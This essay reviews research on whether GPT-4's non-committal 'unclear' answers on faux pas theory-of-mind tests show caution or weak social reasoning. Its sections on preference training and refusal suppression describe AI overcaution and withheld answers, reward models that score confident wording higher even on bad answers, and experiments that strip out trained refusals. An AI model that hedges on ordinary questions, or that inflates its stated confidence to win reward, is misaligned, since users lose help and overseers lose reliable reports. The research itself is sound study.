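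Some of the test's questions are open to criticism whatever one thinks of GPT-4. In one story, Emma badly wants to win a writing competition but is away when the class learns that Alice has won. The next day Alice tells Emma she is sorry about Emma's story. Emma asks what she means, and Alice says, "Oh nothing." The belief question is whether Alice realised that Emma hadn't heard the results.

Alice hadn't realised her mistake when she offered her sympathy, but she almost certainly had by the time she said "Oh nothing". Both people and models sometimes answered based on the later moment, and Strachan and colleagues accepted those answers as correct for this story alone. Leaving the story out didn't change the overall pattern of results.

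The adult version avoids this problem in several places by specifying the time. For example, one question is whether the guest knew what kind of pie it was *when he smelled it*. In another story, Joe mocks a new boy, Mike, who is in one of the toilet cubicles and walks out a moment later. The question in the child version is only whether Joe knew Mike was there, and the adult version adds "when Joe was talking to Peter".

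The control stories in the child version are worse. In one, Jeff says he hates school because it's so small, in front of David, whose mother teaches there. The belief question is whether Jeff knew about David's mother, and his remark gives hardly any clue. In another, Simon buys Robert a toy car, and the question is whether Simon knew that Robert had given it to him. The names are reversed, so the question has no sensible answer. The scoring instructions give no answers to these questions and tell the marker to "use common sense". GPT-4 never saw these stories, so they didn't lower its score, but a respondent who said it was unclear whether Jeff knew would be more justified than a marker who deducted a point for that answer.

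The test's first question, whether anyone said something they shouldn't have, was also a problem. A sizeable minority answered "no" because they didn't want to blame the speaker, though they could usually still pick out the hurtful remark when asked for it next. One wrote that nothing was "wrong", but that if he had to choose, it was probably the part about not liking apple. In the later experiment, only about 84% of people answered "yes" to the first question after a faux pas. The adult version adds "or something awkward" to the question, which makes people less likely to read it as being about blame.

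Strachan and colleagues changed the scoring to allow for this misreading, so it is fair to ask why they didn't make the same allowance for a model that read the belief question strictly. Part of the reason is that these people had plainly understood the speaker's ignorance, whereas the GPT models' replies at best listed it as a possibility. The allowance also didn't create the gap between people and GPT-4. When the researchers went back to the all-four rule, human scores fell significantly but were still higher than GPT-4's.

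### Stories where people agree

If GPT-4 said "unclear" because some stories are ambiguous, it should have done so mainly on the stories that divide people. But when Strachan and colleagues compared scores item by item, they found no systematic tendency for people and models to fail on the same items. Their published example of GPT-4's caution is the curtains story, which they chose because people agreed about it. The reviewer's defence is reasonable for the pie story, but it doesn't extend to one where 47 of 51 people gave the same answer.

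This objection does not apply to the text reading, which makes "unclear" correct however strongly people agree. But none of the ten original stories states outright what the speaker knew, so a model that always took the question this way should have been non-committal nearly every time. GPT-3.5 came close to that, but GPT-4 answered "no" more often than not, and on a few stories it did so in every chat.

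Perhaps GPT-4 used the text reading but accepted an implication when it was strong enough. Some stories imply the speaker's ignorance much more strongly than others. When a neighbour looks at Sally and says she hasn't met "this little boy", she almost certainly doesn't know Sally is a girl. Researchers could test this explanation by asking people to rate how strongly each story implies the speaker's ignorance, then checking whether GPT-4 gave its "unclear" answers to the stories with the lowest ratings. They wouldn't need access to the old model, because Strachan and colleagues have made every response public.

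## The view that failing to commit is a failure of social reasoning

GPT-4 may have deserved its low score. This reading is harsher than the previous two, in which GPT-4 either had worked out the answer but was too cautious to give it, or reasonably wrote "it is unclear." People work out what others know in order to decide what to do, and a system that lists the possibilities without settling on one has done only part of that.

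### Thinking for the sake of acting

Lisa has just insulted the curtains in Jill's bedroom, and Jill has a second or two to reply. If Lisa doesn't know the curtains are new, Jill can laugh and tell her, but if Lisa does know, the insult may have been deliberate. Jill has no way of checking. She would be right to think the matter is unclear, but that doesn't help her choose a reply.

Strachan and colleagues make this argument, although they also defend GPT-4's competence. They write that human thinking is "first and last, for the sake of doing". People dislike being uncertain about one another and will make sacrifices to reduce that uncertainty. Theory of mind helps them combine the situation, past experience and social norms, settle on a likely explanation and act on it. The researchers argue that GPT models were able to do the same but answered conservatively. Like Albergo's thesis, they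 link this to the model's lack of a body. Brains have to choose between approaching and avoiding, fighting and fleeing, or cooperating and defecting, and deliberating for too long is harmful, so they have more to gain than a chatbot from narrowing down the possibilities.

In a reply to a reviewer, published by Nature Human Behaviour, they went further and said that using theory of mind to predict what others will do requires commitment. The usual definition of theory of mind includes predicting behaviour, so they came close to conceding the critics' case.

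But people often act without making up their minds, as when they take an umbrella because it might rain. Jill could mention lightly that she has just bought the curtains, which is a sensible reply whether or not Lisa knew. To act well under uncertainty, she needs some sense of which possibility is likelier, and GPT-4 could identify that for every story when the researchers asked. Declining to commit until the question is reworded is different from being unable to commit. GPT-4 also correctly predicted where a character would look in the false belief test, though that test leaves little doubt about what the character believes.

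The objection that GPT-4 didn't draw the inference spontaneously is harder to answer. Jill doesn't need to be asked which possibility is more likely. If GPT-4 compared the two only because the new wording required it to, it lacked a habit that people rely on all day, and calling this an "excess of caution" understates the failure.

### Circular explanations

GPT-4's perfect score on the likelihood question is the best evidence that it could make the inference, so it matters how the model reached its answers. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 often gave a reason for their answers without being asked. Strachan and colleagues sorted the correct answers into four kinds in their paper's supplement, and the table paraphrases their example of each.

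| Kind of answer | Example |
|---|---|
| Full explanation | Alice probably didn't realise that Emma hadn't heard the results, because she would otherwise have taken more care not to reveal them. |
| Event explanation | Becky probably didn't know that Simon was sick, because she arrived after the class had heard the news. |
| No explanation | Richard probably didn't remember that the toy aeroplane came from James, because his comment suggests that he didn't appreciate the gift. |
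| Circular explanation | Lisa probably didn't know the curtains were new, because she made the comment without realising that Jill had just bought them. |

The full explanation includes what Alice would have done if she had known. The researchers regard this as the kind of reasoning that solves a faux pas. The circular explanation assumes what it is meant to explain.

Both models rarely gave full explanations. More often they repeated events from the story, and their most frequent kind of elaboration was circular. The researchers took this as a sign that the models reached some correct answers without making a correct inference.

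However, a poor explanation doesn't show that the inference was poor. English speakers know that "a big red bus" is right and "a red big bus" is wrong, but few can give the rule. In the examples above, the explanation also comes after the answer. Language models write text in order, so the explanation can't have produced the answer, and a circular explanation is weak evidence of how the model reached its answer.

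The researchers also had no human explanations to compare with these, because they gave this version of the test only to models. If asked whether Lisa knew, many people might well answer "no, she didn't realise" and say no more. The researchers also never asked GPT-4 to explain a remark, because it never needed the follow-up question.

The categories are also debatable. The answer about Richard counts as no explanation, even though it identifies the remark that gives him away. A better test of whether GPT-4 used the story is whether its answers change when the remark changes, and in the later experiment they did.

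### Memorised answers and shortcuts

The paper's most sceptical reviewer had a broader doubt, which applied to GPT-4's successes as well as its failure. In the second round of review, the reviewer compared the classic tests to a multiplication problem. A child who can work out 241 × 3728 on the spot probably knows how to multiply. But if a machine's training text contains 10,000 copies of that problem with its answer, 898,448, the machine's correct answer shows very little, and a mistake on 361 × 1261 is a reason to doubt that it can multiply at all. The reviewer thought the Sally-Anne test was like the first problem, because its text appears throughout the scientific literature.

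Hu and colleagues similarly imagine a program that answers multiplication problems by looking them up in a table and adds a new entry whenever it gets one wrong. Its scores keep rising, but it never learns to multiply. They worry that companies improve closed models in much the same way, by training them on the examples that critics publish.

If GPT-4 passed the familiar tests by such means, its low faux pas score might be the more accurate measure of its social reasoning. An earlier study, *How Well Do Large Language Models Perform on Faux Pas Tests?* (Shapira, Zwirn and Goldberg, 2023), had already found that language models do badly on the faux pas test. It tested 14 models, not including GPT-4, on the child version, which has ten faux pas stories and ten controls. A language-technology researcher and a clinical psychologist marked the answers by hand.

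Shapira and colleagues first asked ChatGPT an open-ended question about whether anyone in each of 20 stories had said something they shouldn't have. Its replies contained the right answer for 18 of the stories, but all 20 were equivocal, with phrases such as "difficult to say for sure". All 20 also sounded persuasive. The researchers attributed this to the ELIZA effect (named after a 1960s chatbot), in which people read understanding into a fluent reply even when it doesn't answer the question.

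To prevent equivocation, the researchers then told the models to answer all four questions without explanation, to say only "yes" or "no" where possible, and to give the most probable answer if in doubt. Under the original all-four rule, the best two models, both versions of Google's Flan-T5, each passed four of the ten faux pas stories, and ChatGPT passed three. Children aged 9 to 11 pass about eight.

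The whole-story score doesn't show how ChatGPT did on the belief question, so its failure after the researchers told it to commit is weaker evidence against the hyperconservatism hypothesis than it first seems. ChatGPT answered the belief question correctly for seven of the ten faux pas stories and nine of the ten controls, where the answer is usually "yes", so it wasn't just repeating one answer. It did worst on the first question, which many of the human volunteers in the later study also got wrong. It also passed nine of the ten controls, while the Flan-T5 models passed none because, when asked what the offensive remark was, they named one that didn't exist. Shapira and colleagues caution that 20 stories are too few to rank the models.

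Their second experiment supports this view more strongly. They explained what a faux pas is, gave two examples and asked four of the models to write new ones. ChatGPT wrote eight, but every one stated outright that the speaker didn't know something. When the researchers asked it to leave this for the reader to infer, it either changed nothing or cut so much that the faux pas disappeared. GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, wrote ten stories with no faux pas in any of them. In one, Emily is embarrassed because she has forgotten that her parents are rich. Caution doesn't explain these failures, although writing a story is a different skill from understanding one.

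Later work gives a reason to distrust the low whole-story scores. In *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?*, Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues (2025) audited an expanded set of 44 faux pas and control stories. They note that researchers usually ask a model each question separately, whereas people answer all four together. On the 18 stories from the original test that remained after the audit, GPT-4 answered every question correctly for 39% when it saw each question alone, and for 67% when it could also see the earlier questions and its own answers. The gain was smaller for o1, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering (33% to 44%), and a small Llama model did not improve at all. Mousavi and colleagues conclude that such scores, including the higher ones, depend too much on the format to show how well a model reasons.

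#### Tests that people fail too

Strachan and colleagues responded to the sceptical reviewer partly by altering the false belief test and giving the new stories to 757 people as well as the models. In some stories the containers were transparent, and in others the object was on top of a container instead of inside it, so the returning character could see where it was. GPT-4 failed both kinds, but people often did too, saying that the character would look where the object had originally been. Failing these altered tests therefore doesn't show that someone lacks theory of mind.

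The reviewer was not persuaded, and wrote that if a machine fails a set of new multiplication problems, it is no defence that people get some wrong too. The reviewer said one should ask whether the machine and people get them wrong in the same way. Hu and colleagues also note that the models did significantly worse than people on the altered stories.

One kind of altered story supports the reviewer. Lucy puts the orange juice in the cupboard and leaves for school. Mia texts her that she is going to move it to the fridge, and Lucy believes her. People generally realised that Lucy would look in the fridge, but GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 failed. The wording partly explains this, because the story still includes the sentence that Lucy doesn't know what happened in the kitchen while she was away, but people generally answered correctly despite reading the same sentence. This is better evidence of weak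 social reasoning than GPT-4's answer of "unclear" about the curtains. However, the difficulty here is keeping track of what Lucy has heard, so it does not show that declining to commit is itself a failure of reasoning.

### Using a belief without a prompt

Researchers have also tested whether models can act on a character's belief instead of just stating it. In *How Far Are Large Language Models from Agents with Theory-of-Mind?*, Zhou, Madaan and colleagues (2023) adapted about 500 stories of the Sally-Anne type. In one, Owen leaves while a suit is in the cupboard, and Nathan then moves it to a basket. The usual question is where Owen will look for it. In the new version, both men plan to use the suit soon, and the model must choose which of them to help by telling him where it is. It should choose Owen, because Nathan already knows.

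| Respondent | Correct on the usual question (%) | Correct on whom to help (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93 | 50 |
| PaLM 2, larger version (Google) | 87 | 30 |
| PaLM 2, smaller version (Google) | 87 | 16 |
| GPT-3.5 | 74 | 15 |
| Random guessing | 50 | 26 |
| Humans | 100 | 90 |

The human figure for the new question is strict, since it counts a story as correct only if at least 19 of 20 people agreed on the answer.

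Scores rose sharply when Zhou and colleagues told the models that the useful information was about an object's location, or that Owen would look in the cupboard. They concluded that the models' main difficulty was finding the relevant inference when the question didn't point to it. They also tried a prompt that revealed none of the answer but told the model to predict what might happen next and then consider which action would help. This prompt raised GPT-4's score from 50% to 71%.

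Strachan and colleagues cite this study as a parallel to their own, and it does show the same lack of spontaneity. But caution can't explain it here, because the models had to pick one of the options, and GPT-4 committed to an answer when it offered to help Nathan.

SimpleToM, a benchmark that Yuling Gu and colleagues released in 2024, allows a more direct comparison because it has three questions about the same story. Each story is two sentences long and contains something the character doesn't know. For example, a shopper might carry a carton of milk to the till without knowing it is sour. The questions are whether she knows about the milk, what she will do next and whether her behaviour is reasonable. The first is about her state of mind, and the model has to apply its understanding of that state to answer the other two.

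In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tested three open models on SimpleToM and three other benchmarks. On SimpleToM, the Llama model identified the character's state of mind 99.4% of the time but predicted the behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. Each question had two possible answers, so random guessing would have scored higher. The model was committing to the wrong answer, perhaps because it predicted behaviour as if the character knew what the reader knows. The researchers found mistakes of this kind when they read through the models' errors.

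They then tried to find out how much of this gap they could close:

- Reminding Llama of the character's state of mind raised its behaviour score from 28.9% to 63.2%.
- Briefly training a small set of added weights on related questions with their answers raised it to 37.1%.
- Doing both raised it to 69.7%.
- Showing the model the answered questions without any training raised it to 66.0%, but its score for judging whether the behaviour was reasonable fell from 26.2% to 14.0%.

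So the standard test understated what Llama could do, but the help was uneven. The gap was small or absent on a second benchmark. On a third, which follows characters' mental states over time, one model was better at applying those states than at identifying them. Even when given a table of the characters' mental states, the best model scored 42% on this third benchmark. Saxena and colleagues tested only fairly small models, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, and leave open whether the leading models have the same gap.

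These recoveries are weaker evidence of a hidden ability than GPT-4's answers to the likelihood question, because reminding the model that the shopper doesn't know about the milk supplies the fact it has to use. Asking whether Lisa more likely knew or didn't know gives the model no information about Lisa. But GPT-4's success is also limited evidence, since the SimpleToM results show that a model can identify a person's state of mind almost perfectly and still not use it to predict what that person will do.

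Researchers could check this with the faux pas stories by asking what Lisa will probably say when Jill tells her that the curtains are new. Someone who has understood the story will expect embarrassment or an apology. If a model predicts that but still answers "unclear" when asked what Lisa knew, it is using an inference that it doesn't state. If it also fails to predict reactions like Lisa's across many stories, the critics have a much stronger case.

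## Is preference training the cause of the caution?

The usual explanation for GPT-4's "unclear" answer is that judges in preference training reward answers that sound careful, so the model learns not to commit itself. The GPT-4 study did not test this idea, and much of the evidence from other models goes against it.

### The claim and how to test it

The claim is that preference training made GPT-4 give non-committal answers that it would not have given after instruction tuning alone. To test a claim like this, researchers would instruction-tune a base model, put one copy through preference training and leave another unchanged, then ask both copies the same belief questions in the same words. If the preference-trained copy answered "it is unclear" more often, preference training would be the cause, because it would be the only difference between the two.

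Comparing the base model with the finished chat model isn't enough to show that preference training causes the caution, since any stage of post-training could have produced the difference. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) makes this kind of comparison, treating training on question answering, preferences and safety policies as a single step.

The test should also include questions unrelated to minds, such as whether it had rained in a story that mentions wet pavements. Suppose preference training raises the share of non-committal answers on the belief questions from 10% to 40%. If the share rises just as much on the unrelated questions, the model has become more cautious about unstated facts in general. If it rises only from 10% to 15% on those questions, 25 of the 30 percentage points are specific to questions about beliefs.

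Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, ran the right kind of comparison on other subjects. They instruction-tuned four open base models of 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on the preferred answers from a public collection of human judgements. They then made two preference-trained versions of each tuned model, each with a different algorithm, and ran the same tests at every stage.

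Instruction tuning caused most of the rise in the models' rate of agreement with offensive stereotypes, which went from under 40% to over 80%. It also caused most of the average 25% drop in accuracy on a test of common misconceptions. Preference training was the main reason the models more often revealed personal details that a user had told them to keep private. Someone who had tested only the base and finished models would probably have blamed preference training for all three changes.

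The stereotype test is also relevant to caution, because Li and colleagues sorted the answers into "yes", "no" and "neutral or uncertain". Over 80% of the final answers were "yes", so the models were neutral less than a fifth of the time, even on a subject where neutrality would have been easy to defend. However, the researchers instructed the models to choose between yes and no, which may have discouraged neutral answers.

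### What the GPT-4 study shows about the cause

Strachan and colleagues could work only with finished chat models. They suggested that OpenAI's measures against hallucination might have caused the caution. One of their reviewers was more definite, blaming "safety fine-tuning" in the correspondence that Nature Human Behaviour published. The reviewer thought the fault lay more with the ChatGPT interface than with GPT-4. The researchers agreed that the model was too conservative but didn't address whether safety training had made it so.

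The most sceptical reviewer had asked for a comparison of more models, covering different sizes and both the presence and absence of RLHF. The researchers added three LLaMA2 models of different sizes, but all three were chat versions trained with RLHF, so the study still didn't compare models with and without it. Adding Meta's base versions would have only partly solved this, because they lack instruction tuning as well as RLHF.

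The researchers tested the GPT models through the ChatGPT website, where OpenAI can add instructions that the user doesn't see. They ran LLaMA2 themselves, with one line telling it that it was a helpful AI assistant. Some of GPT-4's caution could therefore have come from OpenAI's instructions rather than from training.

Strachan and colleagues also cite evidence that GPT models became more reluctant over time to answer opinion questions, which fits with growing caution. But OpenAI changed many things between versions, and a company might want to stop a model from giving its own opinions for reasons that don't apply to a question about a story, such as the one about Lisa and the curtains.

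#### LLaMA2 as a counterexample

Meta also used preference training, including judgements about safety, on LLaMA2's chat versions. Yet none of the largest version's 270 answers to the likelihood question was "unsure", and its near-perfect score on the original faux pas test means that few of its answers there could have been non-committal. This suggests that such training is not enough on its own to make a model non-committal.

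The original score is the better evidence, because GPT-3.5 also committed to an answer every time on the likelihood question, even though it almost never did on the original question.

LLaMA2 is evidence against the idea that preference training makes models non-committal regardless of what the judges prefer. OpenAI's preference training could still be the cause of its models' caution, because outsiders don't know which answers OpenAI's judges chose. The researchers' own suggestion, that the caution comes from efforts to reduce hallucination, is not necessarily a rival explanation, because a company can reduce hallucination through preference training by having judges mark down unsupported claims.

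### Preference training and expressed confidence

Several research teams have measured how preference training changes the confidence that models express. They mostly used factual questions, but some compared models before and after the training, which the GPT-4 study did not do.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared two pairs of open models. One model in each pair had only instruction tuning, and the other also had preference training. All four took a multiple-choice test of common sense and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. The models with only instruction tuning used a fairly wide range of ratings, while nearly all the ratings from the preference-trained models were near the top of the scale.

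The researchers then looked for the reason in the reward model, which predicts the judges' choices. They added a high confidence rating to one copy of an answer and a low rating to an identical copy. The reward models consistently scored the copy with the high rating higher, even when the answer was bad. A model trained on such a reward can raise its score just by stating high confidence.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) comes closer to the faux pas case because it deals with words rather than ratings. It distinguishes strengtheners, which express certainty, from weakeners, which express doubt, such as "I think" or "maybe". Base and instruction-tuned models used more weakeners than strengtheners, while preference-trained models did the reverse.

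The reward model in this study gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with strengtheners 0.82 and statements with weakeners −1.86. To see how large that penalty is, one can put the scores into the formula that developers commonly use to train reward models, in which the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

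The average scores for plain and weakened statements differ by 4.03 − (−1.86) = 5.89, which gives a probability of about 99.7% that the plain statement is preferred. This figure is only illustrative, since the scores are averages and this reward model may not use the scale the calculation assumes. But if "She didn't know" has a similar advantage over "She probably didn't know", preference training will remove the "probably" very quickly.

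The human judges had a similar bias, though narrower than the researchers expected. They marked down expressions of doubt but did not favour expressions of certainty. The simple explanation for the models' caution, that judges reward careful-sounding answers, would require judges to favour doubt.

Two papers from 2026 add evidence from factual tasks. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model in several ways on the same data. The model's confidence matched its accuracy well after supervised training, which rewards a model only for reproducing the right answers. The match was worse after direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. For two of the tasks, the worse answer in every pair was an empty string. Training on such pairs teaches a model, among other things, that any answer is better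 than none, so its overconfidence is not surprising.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) changed only the preference dataset used in training. The model made 1,630 confident factual errors (7.3% of answers) after training on one dataset and 1,718 (7.7%) after training on another, which was made up of conversations. The difference is small, but it shows that confidence depends on which preferences the developers use.

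Leng and colleagues showed this more directly by altering the reward. They retrained the reward model to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones, then used it for ordinary preference training. The resulting models expressed confidence that matched their accuracy more closely than did either the ordinary preference-trained models or the instruction-tuned models they had started from. Accuracy stayed about the same or improved. So preference training can make a model more willing to admit doubt if developers reward it for doing so.

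#### Overconfident about facts and cautious about people

These results seem hard to reconcile with GPT-4's failure to commit to an answer about whether Lisa knew about the curtains. Leng and colleagues list OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 among the work that found preference-trained models to be overconfident. The same model apparently gave overconfident answers to exam questions, even though it was too cautious about faux pas stories.

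The two behaviors are compatible. A multiple-choice exam always has a right answer among the options, which the judge or the answer key can check, whereas the text of a faux pas story doesn't settle what the speaker knew. Training a model to answer firmly when it has an answer, and to avoid claims that a text doesn't support, could produce both habits. The studies of confidence are therefore strong evidence against the claim that preference training makes models cautious in general, but much weaker evidence against the claim that OpenAI's training made GPT-4 cautious about this kind of question.

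They also make one part of the hyperconservatism hypothesis more plausible, namely the gap between what a model works out and how firmly it expresses it. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) found such a gap inside several instruction-tuned models, where a small set of components strongly influenced their stated confidence, whether or not their answers were right. That gap produced too much confidence, but a similar one could produce too little. The paper suggests that post-training may strengthen the effect, and calls a comparison of base, instruction-tuned and preference-trained versions a "natural next step".

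Post-training may not be responsible for every such habit. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) studies a related case, how models interpret emotions. It uses 270 everyday scenarios covering 15 emotions, many of them drafted by a GPT model and then checked and edited by people. Eight models rated every scenario as if it had happened to them, and 72 people rated 30 scenarios each. They rated 17 qualities, including how pleasant the situation was and how much effort it took. The models distinguished between emotions much more sharply than people did, and their ratings varied less within each emotion.

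The researchers then tested six versions of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish it at different stages of training. The sharp lines were already there after mid-training, a late phase that comes before post-training, and different kinds of post-training did not change them. This result concerns definite answers about feelings rather than non-committal answers about beliefs, but someone who had seen only the finished models might well have attributed those definite answers to preference training too.

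### Suppressing the tendency to refuse

Another way to study the effect of safety training is to suppress what it added to a finished model. Kim, Street and colleagues did this in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (March 2026) with three open models: Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion. They tested each model as released, and again after suppressing its trained tendency to refuse harmful requests.

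The researchers were interested in mind attribution, which means saying that something has a mind or mental states. Developers often train chatbots not to claim that they are conscious or have feelings. In people, the ability to reason about minds may be closely linked to a readiness to see minds in animals and machines, so the researchers worried that suppressing this readiness in chatbots might damage their ability to reason about minds.

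To measure mind attribution, the researchers used a standard questionnaire with some additions. A typical question is "To what extent does a cheetah experience emotions?", answered on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 10 (very much). Each model answered each question 100 times in both conditions. The table shows how much the average ratings rose when the researchers suppressed the models' tendency to refuse.

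| What the model rated | All three models | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | +2.28 | +1.82 | +3.41 | +1.61 |
| Technology, such as robots and cars | +2.13 | +1.56 | +3.55 | +1.26 |
| Nature, such as the ocean and the wind | +2.32 | +1.42 | +4.11 | +1.41 |
| Animals | +1.62 | +0.88 | +2.92 | +1.07 |
| Itself | +2.07 | +1.26 | +3.16 | +1.75 |
| Humans | +0.74 | +0.38 | +0.55 | +1.28 |

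Every average in the first column is clearly above zero except the one for humans. The rise for humans is borderline significant (p = 0.050) and significantly smaller than the rise for the other entities. The models also became more likely to express belief in God. These changes were not an obvious result of the intervention, because the researchers suppressed a general tendency to refuse harmful requests, mostly for help with things like cyberattacks, which has no special connection with questions about animals such as cheetahs.

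Theory-of-mind accuracy hardly changed. The next table gives the change on each of the three benchmarks Kim and colleagues used, with a rough 95% range calculated from the published standard errors.

| Benchmark | Questions | Possible answers | Change in accuracy (points) | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoToMQA, on what characters think about each other's thoughts | 70 | True or false | +2.4 | −5 to +10 |
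| HI-ToM, on where characters think an object is | 200 | One of several places | −4.2 | −9 to +1 |
| SimpleToM, on what characters know and will do | 400 | A or B | +0.8 | −2 to +4 |

None of the changes was statistically significant, whether or not the models reasoned step by step before answering. Scores on a general knowledge test and on factual questions about the MoToMQA stories didn't change significantly either.

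The ranges are wide, though, and the averages don't show how the models differ. On MoToMQA, Llama's score fell by 8.6 points while the smaller Gemma's rose by 10. Both changes could be noise, since each model answered only 70 questions. The results rule out a large average effect on SimpleToM, but on MoToMQA the average effect could still be a gain or a loss big enough to matter to a developer.

The researchers also compared Llama's internal activity before and after post-training, the study's only such comparison. In the base model, the activity associated with crediting non-human things with minds had little to do with the activity associated with refusing harmful requests. After post-training, the two were more strongly opposed, and their similarity, on a scale from −1 to 1, fell by an average of 0.167. For correct answers about what story characters thought, the corresponding change was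 0.001. Post-training seems to have taught the model to treat statements like "robots have feelings" a little like harmful ones, but not statements like "Arthur wanted to help Marta".

#### The follow-up in July 2026

In July, the same team repeated and extended the work with the same three models in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports the average ratings themselves, which the table shows alongside those of 500 people in the United States.

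| What was rated | As released | With refusal suppressed | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 2.57 |
| Technology | 1.88 | 3.66 | 1.86 |
| Nature | 2.26 | 4.33 | 2.36 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 6.25 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.57 | Not asked |

The rise for humans was no longer even marginal (p = 0.30). On theory of mind, accuracy fell by 1.43 points on MoToMQA and rose by 0.17 on HI-ToM, and neither change was significant. The drop of four points on HI-ToM in March, the result that had come closest to suggesting an effect, had disappeared. (The follow-up left out SimpleToM.)

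Kim and colleagues also pushed the models towards asserting that they were conscious. This raised the ratings for chatbots, technology, nature and animals further, to about 7 or above. The rating for humans stayed the same, and accuracy on the theory-of-mind benchmarks didn't change significantly.

In this table, the average scores of the models as released are close to people's, except about animals, but this is partly because averaging hides large differences between models. Llama gave chatbots 5.65 and the two Gemma models gave them less than 1, so no single model was close to the human figure of 2.57. Safety training evidently differed between Meta and Google, which is another reason not to expect it to have a single effect.

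One remark in the July paper complicates the reassuring result. The researchers write that at the beginning of the study, all the models they looked at did worse on theory of mind when claims of self-consciousness were suppressed, and that this changed with each new release. They give no figures, so it's hard to know how much weight to give the remark. But if they are right, developers separated theory of mind from claims of self-consciousness over time, and that separation may not hold for a model as old as the GPT-4 of early 2023.

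### What refusal leaves unexplained

Kim and colleagues' experiments are good evidence that these models' reluctance to refuse or comply has little to do with their accuracy on theory-of-mind benchmarks. They are much weaker evidence about GPT-4's "unclear" answers.

Refusals could hardly have lowered the models' scores in the March study, because 99.3% of answers were already valid before refusal was suppressed, and 99.5% were valid afterward. Suppressing refusal could still have changed the models' choice of answer, which is what the benchmarks measured.

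None of the three benchmarks offered "unclear" as an option. The models had to choose true or false, A or B, or one of several places. A model with a strong tendency not to commit to an answer would still have had to pick one, so its score would not have shown the tendency.

GPT-4 gave non-committal answers about Lisa rather than refusing to answer. A model that no longer refuses harmful requests may still hedge as much as before, because developers can train the two behaviors separately. Suppressing refusal doesn't return a model to its state before preference training, and the models in both studies kept whatever else they had learned in post-training.

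A model could still be cautious on the questionnaire about minds by picking a low number. In the July study, the larger Gemma model rated its own consciousness 0.00, a valid answer with much the same effect as a stock denial. The two halves of the research therefore differ in format as well as subject, and the format may account for some of the contrast between them. It can't account for all of it, because the questions about humans used the same scale and the ratings on those questions rose much less, even though they were still three points below the maximum.

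#### Having a mind and knowing a fact

That contrast between humans and everything else suggests that the phrase "reluctance to attribute mental states" covers two kinds of question. One is whether something has a mind at all, as when someone asks whether a chatbot has feelings. The other takes the mind for granted and concerns what is in it, as when someone asks whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. A developer may have good reason to train a model to be wary of the first kind, since users can come to believe things about a chatbot that nobody can support, but that reason doesn't apply to questions about what Lisa knew.

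In principle, wariness about discussing minds could have spread to questions about people in stories, just as a general tendency to refuse harmful requests affected ratings of cheetahs and the sea, but there is little sign of this in these three models. This makes it less likely that GPT-4 is cautious because OpenAI trained it to avoid talk of minds and it applied the lesson to people in stories. The result doesn't affect Strachan and colleagues' suggestion that the caution comes from measures against hallucination, because those measures would apply whether or not the missing fact was about a mind.

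Outright refusals are more likely to matter on tests that show real people. Psychologists also measure theory of mind by showing photographs of eyes and asking what the person is feeling. A company might reasonably train a model not to guess a stranger's emotions from a picture, to protect privacy. A refusal would then lower the model's score whether or not it could recognize the emotion. Kim and colleagues' benchmarks consist of text about invented characters, so they can't show how often this happens or how suppressing refusal would change the scores.

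They could, however, extend their experiment to the faux pas stories with little extra work. They would ask the three models the original belief question, let them answer freely with refusal intact and with refusal suppressed, and count how many of each model's answers state that the story doesn't give enough information to tell. If the count fell sharply when refusal was suppressed, the tendency to refuse would be part of the cause. If it stayed the same, safety training in that narrow sense would be ruled out, and the two-copy experiment would still be needed to distinguish the effect of instruction tuning from that of preference training.

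## Do base models know more about other minds than their tuned versions show?

If post-training taught GPT-4 to hold back an answer it could work out, its base model should already have favoured that answer. Comparing base models with their tuned versions is therefore one way to look for social knowledge that training has hidden. Most comparisons so far suggest that tuning leaves accuracy about the same or raises it, and the clearest case of unexpressed knowledge comes from base models. But these studies use simple games or stories about moved objects and painted cups, and none tests a base model on the faux pas stories, which would be the direct test.

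### What would count as hidden knowledge

A model's knowledge about Lisa and the curtains counts as hidden if the base model gives "she didn't know" a much higher probability than "she knew", but the tuned version answers that it is unclear whether she knew.

Suppose a base model reads the story and the belief question, then gives "No" a probability of 0.30 and "Yes" 0.10. The remaining 0.60 goes to words that don't answer the question. If we count only the two answers, the share for "No" is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 75%.

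The researcher also needs stories in which the speaker did know, like the one where Amanda asks Michael whether he still writes poetry. The model is using the remark if the share for "No" drops to 20% in those stories, but not if it stays at 75%.

The tuned version needs the same measurement. If it favours "No" over "Yes" as strongly as the base model does but still writes "unclear" when answering freely, training has changed the reply but not the knowledge. If its probabilities have moved towards an even split, training has changed what the model can tell apart rather than made it more cautious.

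### How to test a model that doesn't answer questions

Researchers usually give a base model an unfinished sentence and compare the probabilities of two endings. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) did this with 41 open models in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*. In one of their passages, David stores some wine in the garage and goes out for snacks. While he is away, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. David comes home, and the passage ends, "David thinks the wine is in the".

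The researchers then took the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "garage" to that of "fridge". If "garage" had a probability of 0.20 and "fridge" 0.05, the ratio would be 4 and its logarithm positive, which counts as a correct answer. In a matching version, David sees Marta move the wine, so "fridge" is correct and the logarithm should be negative.

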